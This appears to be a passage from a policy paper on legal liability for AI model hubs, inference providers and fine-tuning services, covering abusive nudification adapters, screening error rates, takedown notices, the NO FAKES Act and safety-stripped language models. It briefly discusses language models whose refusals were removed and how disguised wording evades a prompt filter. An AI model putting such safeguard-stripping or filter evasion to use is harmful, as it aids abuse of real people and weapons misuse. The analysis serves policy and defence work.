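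By August 2026, the tool had found several Spaces that would undress people in images. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates, so it's hard to estimate how many harmless Spaces a hub would flag by using it.

This kind of test fits the EU's ban on nudification systems fairly well, because it can show directly whether a system makes nudified images reproducibly and without modification. For language models, a platform could send requests that the original model refuses and count how many the altered version answers. That would identify models whose safeguards have been removed quite reliably, but in most countries hosting such a model isn't unlawful in itself.

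### What a 2% error rate means for 2.9 million models

Suppose, using invented percentages, that 0.5% of 2.9 million models are unlawful, and that a test catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. The test would catch 13,775 of the 14,500 unlawful models, but it would also flag 57,710 lawful ones. About 19% of the roughly 71,500 flagged models would be unlawful, so a hub that automatically deleted every flagged model would remove about four lawful models for every unlawful one.

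In general, if p is the share of models that are unlawful, s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of lawful models that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged models that are unlawful is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When p is small, this share depends mostly on f. If the test caught every unlawful model but still wrongly flagged 2% of lawful ones, the share would rise only from 19% to 20%. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 32%.

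The hub could also screen fewer models. The table compares screening every model with screening only the most downloaded 1.5%, or only a risky category, such as adapters of real people. The risky category contains 50,000 models, of which 20% are unlawful.

| What the hub screens | Unlawful models caught | Lawful models flagged | Share of flagged models that are unlawful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
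| All 2.9 million models | 13,775 | 57,710 | 19% |
| The 43,500 most downloaded | 207 | 866 | 19% |
| A risky category of 50,000 | 9,500 | 800 | 92% |

Screening only popular models reduces the number of flagged models to about 1,070, which a small team could examine, though it doesn't make the test more accurate. Those models account for 99.2% of downloads. The hub would still leave more than 14,000 unlawful models unscreened, and a model with few downloads can do serious harm. For example, the only user of an adapter that depicts a colleague may be the person she most needs protection from.

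Screening only a risky category works much better, provided the hub can identify which models belong to it. If the hub relies on tags, uploaders can avoid screening by leaving them out, so it would need a method such as Qiu and colleagues' to sort the adapters. The test is also likely to make more mistakes within the category, because a lawful adapter of a real person resembles an unlawful one far more than a weather model does. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of the lawful adapters in the category, the share of flagged adapters that are unlawful would fall from 92% to 70%.

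Human review of every flagged model may be affordable for a large company. At ten minutes each, 71,500 models would take about 12,000 hours, or a year's work for six or seven people. New uploads would add to that. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which covers January to August, reports that the number of public models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million. That is roughly 75,000 a month, of which the test would flag about 1,900. A volunteer-run hub with fewer models would have less to review, but might have nobody to do it. A copyright complaint like the illustrator's would also probably take longer than ten minutes to review.

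Because EU law rules out a general duty to monitor, a hub there would be screening its whole collection by choice.

### Prompts, outputs and training data

An inference provider can check each request as it arrives. One free tool is hfmlsoc's *ncii-guard-v02*, a small model that flags requests to undress or sexualise someone in a photograph. In a test on 980 English prompts, its strict setting caught 58 of the 70 abusive ones and wrongly flagged three of the other 910. When the testers disguised the wording, it missed 36% of the abusive prompts. According to its documentation, it should be used to support human review, not to block requests automatically.

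The value of such a filter depends on who uses the service. On the test Spaces that AI Forensics ran, about 60% of requests were to undress or sexualise someone. At the error rates above, nearly every prompt flagged there would be abusive. On a general image editor where one request in a thousand was abusive, only about 20% of flagged prompts would be.

The provider can also check the finished picture, which makes disguised wording less useful. It has both the customer's photograph and the edited version, so before returning each result it could run the same face and nudity checks that AI Forensics used.

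A fine-tuning service can examine the training data before it makes the model. When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it passed customers' training data through its moderation system and a checker based on GPT-4. For images, a service could use the methods in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of the huge public dataset LAION-5B that combined exact hashes, hashes that tolerate small changes to a picture, searches for similar images, and classifiers. Unlike hashes, classifiers can find images that have not been identified before, but they make more mistakes.

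Checking sixty photographs is far easier than checking billions. The service could use face-matching software to find that all sixty show the same woman, then ask the customer for evidence that she agreed. The service also knows the base model and can test the finished adapter against it, so, unlike a hub, it doesn't depend on an uploader's description.

People can nonetheless evade the screening of training data, and screening makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to evade it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that current tools could not remove every picture of a child from a dataset. Screening also doesn't help when people build abusive systems from general-purpose models without training them further, as Gorwa and Veale point out.

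### What removal cannot undo

Deleting a model from a hub does not disable copies that people have already downloaded. A phone maker can disable a dangerous app remotely because the phone regularly contacts the company's servers, but a file of weights has no such connection. Adapters are especially hard to contain because they are small enough to send in a message. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that this makes them easy for offenders to exchange.

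The hub may not know who has a copy. If it required people to log in or fill in a form before downloading, it could ask them to delete the file. But it couldn't check whether they had done so, and people who wanted to misuse the model would be the least likely to comply.

If a hub deletes a model, applications that download it each time they start will fail until their developers find another source. Applications with a saved copy will keep working. Downloading at startup seems to be common. The AI Wire reports that one small language model had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, far more than Hugging Face's 18 million users could plausibly have made by hand.

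The timing of a test matters as well as its accuracy. If 200 people download an adapter in its first week and the hub then deletes it, up to 200 copies remain. Testing each model before publication would prevent those downloads. But if the hub receives 75,000 new models a month and the test has a 2% rate of false alarms, it would also delay about 1,500 lawful models a month until someone reviewed them.

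## Likely effects of four liability rules on hubs, inference providers and fine-tuning services

Testing every model before publication costs money and delays lawful uploads, so few platforms will do it unless they risk something worse by not testing. How much they risk depends on the liability rule, and lawmakers could choose among at least four kinds:

- Broad immunity, under which a platform is not liable for what its users upload, run or train. Section 230 gives hubs something close to this.
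- A safe harbour lost after notice, under which a platform has protection until it receives a valid complaint and fails to act. The DMCA works this way.
- A safe harbour conditional on reasonable care, under which a platform keeps its protection only if it takes sensible precautions, whether or not anyone complains. The safeguards test in the EU's nudification ban is similar.
- A FOSTA-style exception, under which platforms keep their immunity except for one named harm, and face damages or prison for facilitating it. The harm considered here is sexual imagery of real people without their consent.

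The comparison below assumes that each rule applies to all three kinds of platform and that child abuse imagery remains a crime throughout.

### Twelve predictions

Hubs now do little to check who uploads to them. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), anyone can freely upload models to Hugging Face, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub, and Hugging Face is the only platform compared that runs comprehensive automated security scans. It has a commercial reason to scan for malware, which would harm its own users. That reason does not usually extend to protecting a woman whose face appears in an adapter, because she is rarely a user.

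Copying limits what any rule for a single hub can achieve. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 image models on eight hubs whose pages advertised content that at least one major hub restricts. Most were for sexual material or copyrighted characters and only 935 were for the likenesses of real people, so this is not a count of unlawful models. About 41% were copies from other hubs. Many were on CivArchive, which indexes models from other sites and publishes no content policy. Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, and CivArchive added a large batch of Civitai's models the next day. This looks more like a bulk import than creators leaving Civitai, because the number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed (451 in April and 446 in May). CivArchive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed. Wang and colleagues also found 3,930 listings for such models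 at two companies that run models for customers.

In the table, confidence is high where several kinds of evidence agree, medium where the evidence comes from a similar market or the reasoning has few steps, and low where the prediction is mostly conjecture.

| Rule | Platform | Likely response | Main evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity | Hub | Removes models that embarrass it or trouble its suppliers, and rarely checks uploaders | Hugging Face and Civitai since 2022 | High |
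| Immunity | Inference provider | Adds filters after bad publicity, and otherwise offers popular adapters | OctoML's safeguards; the listings found by Wang and colleagues | Medium |
| Immunity | Fine-tuning service | Looks for child abuse images, but seldom asks whether the people in photographs agreed | Criminal law; few public records | Low |
| Notice | Hub | Deletes nearly every reported adapter untested, and leaves unreported copies | Sham complaints; the X test; GitHub | High |
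| Notice | Inference provider | Unloads reported adapters, but does little about prompts, which victims never see | Hosts' handling of notices | Medium |
| Notice | Fine-tuning service | Changes almost nothing, because victims don't learn about private training | Short reasoning | Medium |
| Reasonable care | Hub | Screens risky categories and verifies heavy uploaders; some small hubs stop accepting models of real people | Detection tests; the few accounts behind many copies | Medium |
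| Reasonable care | Inference provider | Filters prompts and pictures, keeps logs and charges slightly more | Existing filters; control over every request | Medium |
| Reasonable care | Fine-tuning service | Matches faces in training photographs and asks for proof of consent | Face matching is easy on sixty photographs | Medium |
| Named harm | Hub | Bans all models of real people within weeks, and copies move to archives | Craigslist; Civitai's ban; Wang and colleagues | High |
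| Named harm | Inference provider | General services block nudity, and nudification services move abroad | The sites that replaced Backpage | Medium |
| Named harm | Fine-tuning service | Refuses photographs of people or demands identity documents, so some customers train at home | Home graphics cards are sufficient | Low |

Prices would change mainly at platforms that already charge. An inference provider that sells pictures for a few cents each can recover the cost of a filter by adding a fraction of a cent to the price, and a fine-tuning service can add the cost of an identity check to each job. A hub that gives files away has no price to raise, so it will save money by deleting or refusing models.

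Identity checks would affect uploaders much more than downloaders. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which reports on a workshop held by GitHub and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, points out that enforcement depends on user accounts, which a hub has for everyone who uploads but not always for those who download. Checking even a few uploaders could help. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived model files on Hugging Face to only 424 accounts. The burden would fall on people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as artists who make lawful adult work.

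Whether platforms leave the market depends on how large the penalty is and whether they can pay it. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would give people a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and face. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work. The technology trade association CCIA, which opposes the bill, puts a typical early-stage start-up's total capital at $8.7 million, so twelve works at the maximum would bankrupt it. Courts would seldom award that much, but founders would have to consider the possibility when deciding whether to accept adapters that replicate real people. In the earlier worked example, damages of $750,000 would lower the hub's removal threshold from 0.2% to less than 0.03%.

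### One complaint under each rule

Suppose a woman finds an adapter on a large hub that a stranger trained on photographs of her. A smaller hub has a copy, and so does an archive abroad that ignores complaints. Users of the large hub have merged the adapter into twelve other models. Seven of these merges still reproduce her face, so ten files can make pictures of her, counting the original and its two copies. The other five merges dilute the adapter too much for her to be recognisable. Only four of the twelve merges list the original as a parent, and three of those reproduce her face. These figures are invented, though the share of merges that list a parent is close to the 30% of Hugging Face models that list a base model.

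Under immunity, she can only appeal to the platforms' own rules. If the sample pictures on the adapter's page show no nudity, the large hub may decide that the page breaks no rule. Even if it eventually deletes the original adapter because a journalist asks about it, the merges may stay up because nobody searches for them, and the smaller hub may not reply.

Under a notice rule, she sends links to the original adapter and the four merges that name it to the large hub. The hub deletes all five without running them, including one that can't reproduce her. The smaller hub also complies. Four merges that reproduce her stay up because neither she nor the hub knows they are related to the adapter.

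A duty of reasonable care gives the large hub a reason to look for the harmful merges. It compares the adapter's weights with those of other models, finds six of the seven, and generates a plain portrait from each to see whose face appears. It deletes those six and keeps the five harmless merges. It also sends the file's hash to the smaller hub, which deletes its copy. This work might take an employee several hours, and the files earn the hub a few dollars.

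Under a FOSTA-style exception, the large hub probably deletes the original, all twelve merges and every other adapter of a real person without investigating, much as Craigslist closed its personals section. The smaller hub does the same or shuts down. Before the deadline, users save thousands of files and send them to the archive.

| Rule | Harmful files still available, out of 10 | Harmless merges deleted, out of 5 |
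| --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity | 9 | 0 |
| Notice | 5 | 1 |
| Reasonable care | 2 | 0 |
| Named harm | 1, plus any new copies | 5, plus thousands of unrelated models |

The reasonable-care rule does best here partly because the example assumes a hub with capable staff and an accurate test. A volunteer-run hub might delete everything under the same rule.

The archive keeps its copy under all four rules, but it may depend on businesses that the law can reach. CivArchive often links to files that volunteers have stored on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues found such files in 942 repositories there, 62% of which had no model card. If one of those files were an exact copy of the woman's adapter, Hugging Face could find it by its hash, even if its name were uninformative. Most casual users want a web page that makes the picture for them, and the company running that page can remove the adapter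 from its service even when nobody can delete it from the internet. Of the 3,930 listings at inference providers, 1,517 matched models on CivArchive. Duties on inference providers can therefore reduce the harm from a file that hubs have failed to contain.

### The case for immunity and the case for stricter duties

Defenders of immunity see the thousands of unrelated deletions as the main danger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that platforms with limited staff and large legal risks will predictably remove lawful material that resembles what the law forbids. It also emphasises the cost of winning a case, citing a 2019 estimate by Engine, a group that supports start-ups. Engine estimated that getting a suit dismissed at the outset usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while a case that goes further can cost hundreds of thousands.

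Litigation costs are a particularly good argument against a rule of reasonable care. A judge can apply immunity by reading the complaint, but whether a hub took reasonable care depends on evidence about its staff, its tests and what other hubs do. A careful hub might run out of money defending itself even if it won every case. A rule that listed specific precautions would let judges dismiss more cases early, although the list would soon become outdated.

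The Cato Institute also cites a study by the technology writer Mike Masnick, in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with less than 8% of digital music start-ups, which operate under the DMCA. This comparison is weak evidence about liability rules because music services must also license songs from a few large companies, and that alone could explain many of the failures.

Victims can answer that somebody always bears the burden of checking models, and that immunity puts it on them. The woman in the example has to search several sites for files with generic names, and the stranger who made the adapter may be impossible to find or too poor to pay damages. Voluntary rules have often failed people like her, as the test on X showed.

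Some platforms have also failed to act on information that was easy to find. Wang and colleagues identified sixteen models of named content creators with descriptions stating that the training pictures came from those people's social media. A hub could have found these models by reading its own pages. Gorwa and Veale report that when an artist known as SamDoesArts complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai staff emailed him to announce a contest for the model that best "steals" his art. Immunity protects platforms that behave this way as fully as those that try to help.

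Other evidence for stricter duties is weaker. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) holds distribution platforms mainly responsible for how easily people can get abusive models, and reports over 29,000 search results on Civitai and Hugging Face for terms associated with abuse. The terms include "undress" but also "realistic" and "girl", so many of the results may be unrelated to abuse.

Some writers favour a narrower law as a compromise. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* suggests that Congress could target specific, well-defined harms while courts work out who is responsible for AI output. Such a law would also need to define clearly the conduct it punishes, because FOSTA named the harm but left "facilitating" vague.

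The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines the conduct more carefully. As introduced in May, it makes a tool unlawful if the tool is "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of a specifically identified individual, has little other commercial purpose, or is promoted for that use. The woman's adapter would almost certainly qualify, while a general image model would not. But an image editor that undresses whoever appears in a photograph isn't designed around a particular person, so the provision probably wouldn't cover the tools that most users of AI Forensics' test Spaces wanted. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee replaced the original text before advancing the bill on June 18.

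### What a notice should contain

A safe harbour works better if a hub can check complaints easily. Gorwa and Veale point out that nobody knows how much evidence should oblige a hub to act, especially when verifying it would require scientific analysis. They propose "evidence packs", templates that list what complainants should submit for each type of harm. Srikumar and colleagues similarly recommend structured reporting forms so that hubs can review large numbers of complaints.

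For an adapter, a good notice would identify the exact file by its address, version and hash, because different versions on one page can behave differently. It would also describe a test that the hub can repeat:

1. Load the adapter into a stated base model, at a stated strength.
2. Enter a stated prompt, including any trigger word, and a stated seed (the number that determines the random noise from which the picture starts).
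3. Repeat with nine other seeds and report how many of the ten pictures show the person.
4. Compare the pictures with a photograph of her, which the hub keeps private.

The hub could repeat this test in a few minutes and use the count to separate adapters that reliably show her from those that almost never do. It should prompt for an ordinary portrait, so that nobody has to make another fake nude to prove the complaint. The trigger word is often easy to find, since at least one was disclosed for 77% of the models that Wang and colleagues studied.

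Victims shouldn't have to run the test themselves, since many couldn't. They should be able to send a link and a photograph and leave the test to the hub or to a "trusted flagger", an expert organisation whose complaints the hub handles first. The law should forbid anyone except authorised bodies from running such tests for child abuse material, and in those cases a hub should act on the report alone.

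For a copyright complaint, the illustrator would submit a prompt, the picture it produced and the drawing that the picture allegedly copies. The hub would still have to judge whether the adapter had copied more than her style.

### Counter-notices and false notices

Like the Take It Down Act, earlier versions of the NO FAKES Act had no counter-notice procedure. In written answers to the Senate, the law professor Ramsey (2024) warned that strict liability would chill protected speech and recommended a safe harbour with takedown and counter-notice procedures. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the most significant change in the 2026 bill is a new procedure modelled on the DMCA's.

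A counter-notice should be particularly useful in disputes about consent, because an uploader who has a woman's written permission can produce it. Satire or fair use is harder to establish, because the hub must make a legal judgement.

While a dispute continues, the hub can restrict access to a model without deleting it. Gorwa and Veale describe measures such as switching off the browser demo, hiding the model from search or requiring a login, though they doubt that logins achieve much when nobody verifies the account holder's details. These measures might still be adequate for a disputed parody of a politician, but a disputed sexual model should stay offline until someone decides the case, because a single day of downloads can cause permanent harm.

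Counter-notices alone won't prevent much over-removal, since uploaders contest very few removals. EFF's *What Proponents of Digital Replica Laws Can Learn* (2025) criticises proposals to copy the DMCA's takedown process for digital replicas. A statute could create an appeal body like the one in the maze experiment, or protect hubs that refuse a complaint for good reasons. An earlier version of the NO FAKES Act limited damages to $1 million for an online service with an objectively reasonable belief that the material wasn't a digital replica, according to American Action Forum's *The Pros and Cons of the NO FAKES Act*. That limit gives a hub that earns $2 from an adapter little reason to resist a complaint. The hub would have a much stronger reason if the law fully protected it when it repeated the complainant's test and got a different result.

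The reproducible test would also expose many false notices. A rival who makes a picture with another model and blames the illustrator's competitor can't supply a seed that makes the accused adapter produce it. The hub should compare the content of the pictures, not every pixel, because different hardware can produce slightly different images. Penalties could then vary with fault. A company that sends thousands of automated notices should pay a fixed sum for each wrongful removal that a simple check would have prevented. An individual who makes an honest mistake should pay nothing, or victims will be afraid to complain. The DMCA's existing penalty for knowing misrepresentation would rarely cover a careless bulk notice like Anthropic's.

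### Copies and merged descendants

When a host has no duty to look for copies of a harmful program, some can still be available years after it disables others. Gorwa and Veale report that in 2019 GitHub disabled copies of DeepNude, an application that made fake nudes of women, but that several copies were still available in late 2023.

The NO FAKES Act, as introduced, includes a limited "staydown" duty. After a valid notice about a replica, sites built around user uploads would have to remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint. CCIA criticised the 2025 version for making platforms block all future matches. Compliance seems fairly easy for exact copies, since a hub can compare hashes automatically, but it would be much harder if courts expected a hub to catch altered copies too. In the May text, the duty covered replicas such as pictures and recordings but not the tools that make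 them. A hub would therefore have to remove a fake picture each time someone uploaded it, but could wait for a new notice before removing a re-uploaded adapter.

Extending the duty to exact copies of the adapter, including private ones, would be more useful. Civitai once advertised a storage feature called Vault that would let users keep access to models after they were deleted from the public site. A duty limited to public pages would leave such copies in place.

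A hub should have to test each merge that names the removed adapter as a parent, and any other merged descendants that a reasonably priced search would find, but it should delete only those that fail. In the worked example, the hub would keep the five harmless merges.

Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs also share hashes of models that break their policies, along with signals about removals. Cooperating hubs could then remove those files quickly. But the ten categories of harm they studied cover everything restricted by at least one of seven hubs, including lawful pornography. If hubs shared hashes for all of it, the strictest hub's rules would gradually apply everywhere. A shared list should therefore include only models that are probably unlawful, and hubs should tell each other when they restore a file after an appeal.

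### Small platforms and voluntary screening

Lawmakers often exempt small companies from expensive duties, but company size is a poor guide to the harm a model hub can do, because a few volunteers can run an archive of thousands of abusive adapters. Small hubs could reasonably be exempt from screening uploads, but they should still have to answer notices and delete exact copies, which costs little.

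The site's purpose should count as well. Under the May text of the NO FAKES Act, a site whose primary function is to offer tools for unauthorised replicas could be liable even without a formal notice if it knew what it was offering or deliberately avoided finding out. Protection could also vary with risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by Wong, of the R Street Institute, to give developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, broad shields against liability for misuse by others. A hub could use a similar division to decide which uploads to test first, though uploaders would have an incentive to label their models as educational.

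Any liability rule based on knowledge needs to protect platforms that screen voluntarily, because otherwise they would be safer not screening. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hubs could review the documentation of some models before publication, but warn that doing so might make a hub look like a publisher. The May text of the NO FAKES Act provides that using a tool to remove content voluntarily "shall not alone confer actual knowledge" of a violation.

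It is harder to decide what should happen after the tool flags something. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, suggests cheap automated scans followed by human checks. The law could follow the same steps. An automatic flag would count as knowledge only once a reviewer confirmed it, and the hub would have to review each flag within a fixed period so that it couldn't ignore flags indefinitely.

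Automatic flags are also easy to manipulate, so a hub that deleted everything its scanner flagged would let outsiders influence what it hosts. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases to their models' pages. The developers described the phrases as protection against theft, and the phrases may also cause strict sites to remove unauthorised copies.

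NIST also recommends that AI developers promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test models in good faith. Hubs could make the same promise, and a statute could reinforce it. Much of the evidence about abusive adapters comes from academics and journalists, some of whom avoided running the models.

### Models that could help with cyber or biological attacks

None of these notice procedures would do much about safety-stripped language models. If someone used one to plan a biological attack, no victim could complain until after the attack, when thousands of people might have claims but little proof of which model the attacker had used.

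An example with invented figures shows how this weakens deterrence. Suppose a hub has 12,000 safety-stripped models that together have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of making a $20 billion attack possible. The expected harm is $20 million a year, or about $1,700 per model. Suppose also that the hub is strictly liable, that it could pay at most $1 billion, and that the victims would have a 1% chance of proving that a model from the hub made the attack possible. Its expected liability is then

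0.001 × 0.01 × $1 billion = $10,000 a year,

or 83 cents per model. If each model earns the hub $2 a year, it will keep them all. With a 5% chance of proof, the expected liability would rise to $4.17 per model and the hub would delete them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on proof, even though liability is strict.

Proof would be hard to get. NIST observes that such harms often require a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and may also require physical equipment and materials. The attackers may have had other tools that worked equally well. If they ran a downloaded model on their own computer, there may be no record of what they asked it. A defendant could also argue that the attackers would have found the same file elsewhere, which would often be true because many sites host copies.

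American courts have been reluctant to hold a platform responsible for an attack just because the attackers used its service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the families of people killed by ISIS argued that social media companies had aided the attack by leaving the group's material online. As the Cato Institute recounts, the Supreme Court held that failing to remove enough of it did not amount to intentional help. A hub with three million models could make a similar argument, but its case would be weaker if it had ignored a specific warning about one of them.

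European product liability law may do little to make ordinary hubs liable, although *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that hosts, cloud providers and fine-tuning services would be liable for foreseeable harm from inadequate safeguards. The EU directive treats a platform as responsible only if it appears to be the supplier, which an ordinary hub usually does not.

A FOSTA-style exception for weapons would probably make hubs delete more models. If it punished "facilitating" an attack, a cautious hub might ban every model labelled "uncensored", including those with lawful uses. An offence limited to models made or adapted for weapons would miss most safety-stripped models, because their makers adapted them to refuse nothing, without a particular crime in mind.

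Liability should work better against businesses that run or train these models. An inference provider may have logs of an attacker's prompts and the model's answers, which would solve much of the problem of proof. A fine-tuning service can see that a customer wants to train a model on dangerous biological data. Liability would give these companies good reasons to filter requests and check customers' identities, although some attackers would switch to their own machines.

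For hubs, regulation before an attack seems more promising than damages afterwards. A regulator could fine a hub for failing to take specified precautions, without having to prove that any model caused harm. It could also send notices itself on behalf of future victims. The hub wouldn't have to test all 12,000 models equally. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge of biology or hacking, so the greatest risk comes from the much smaller number of altered models built on the most capable base models.

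NIST addresses its guidelines mainly to the original developers, who can test a model with its safeguards removed and delay its release if the risk is too high. A developer that withholds a dangerous model's weights prevents every later copy, while a hub can only remove the copies it finds. NIST's draft covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, a scope that suits this problem reasonably well but excludes older image models such as Stable Diffusion.
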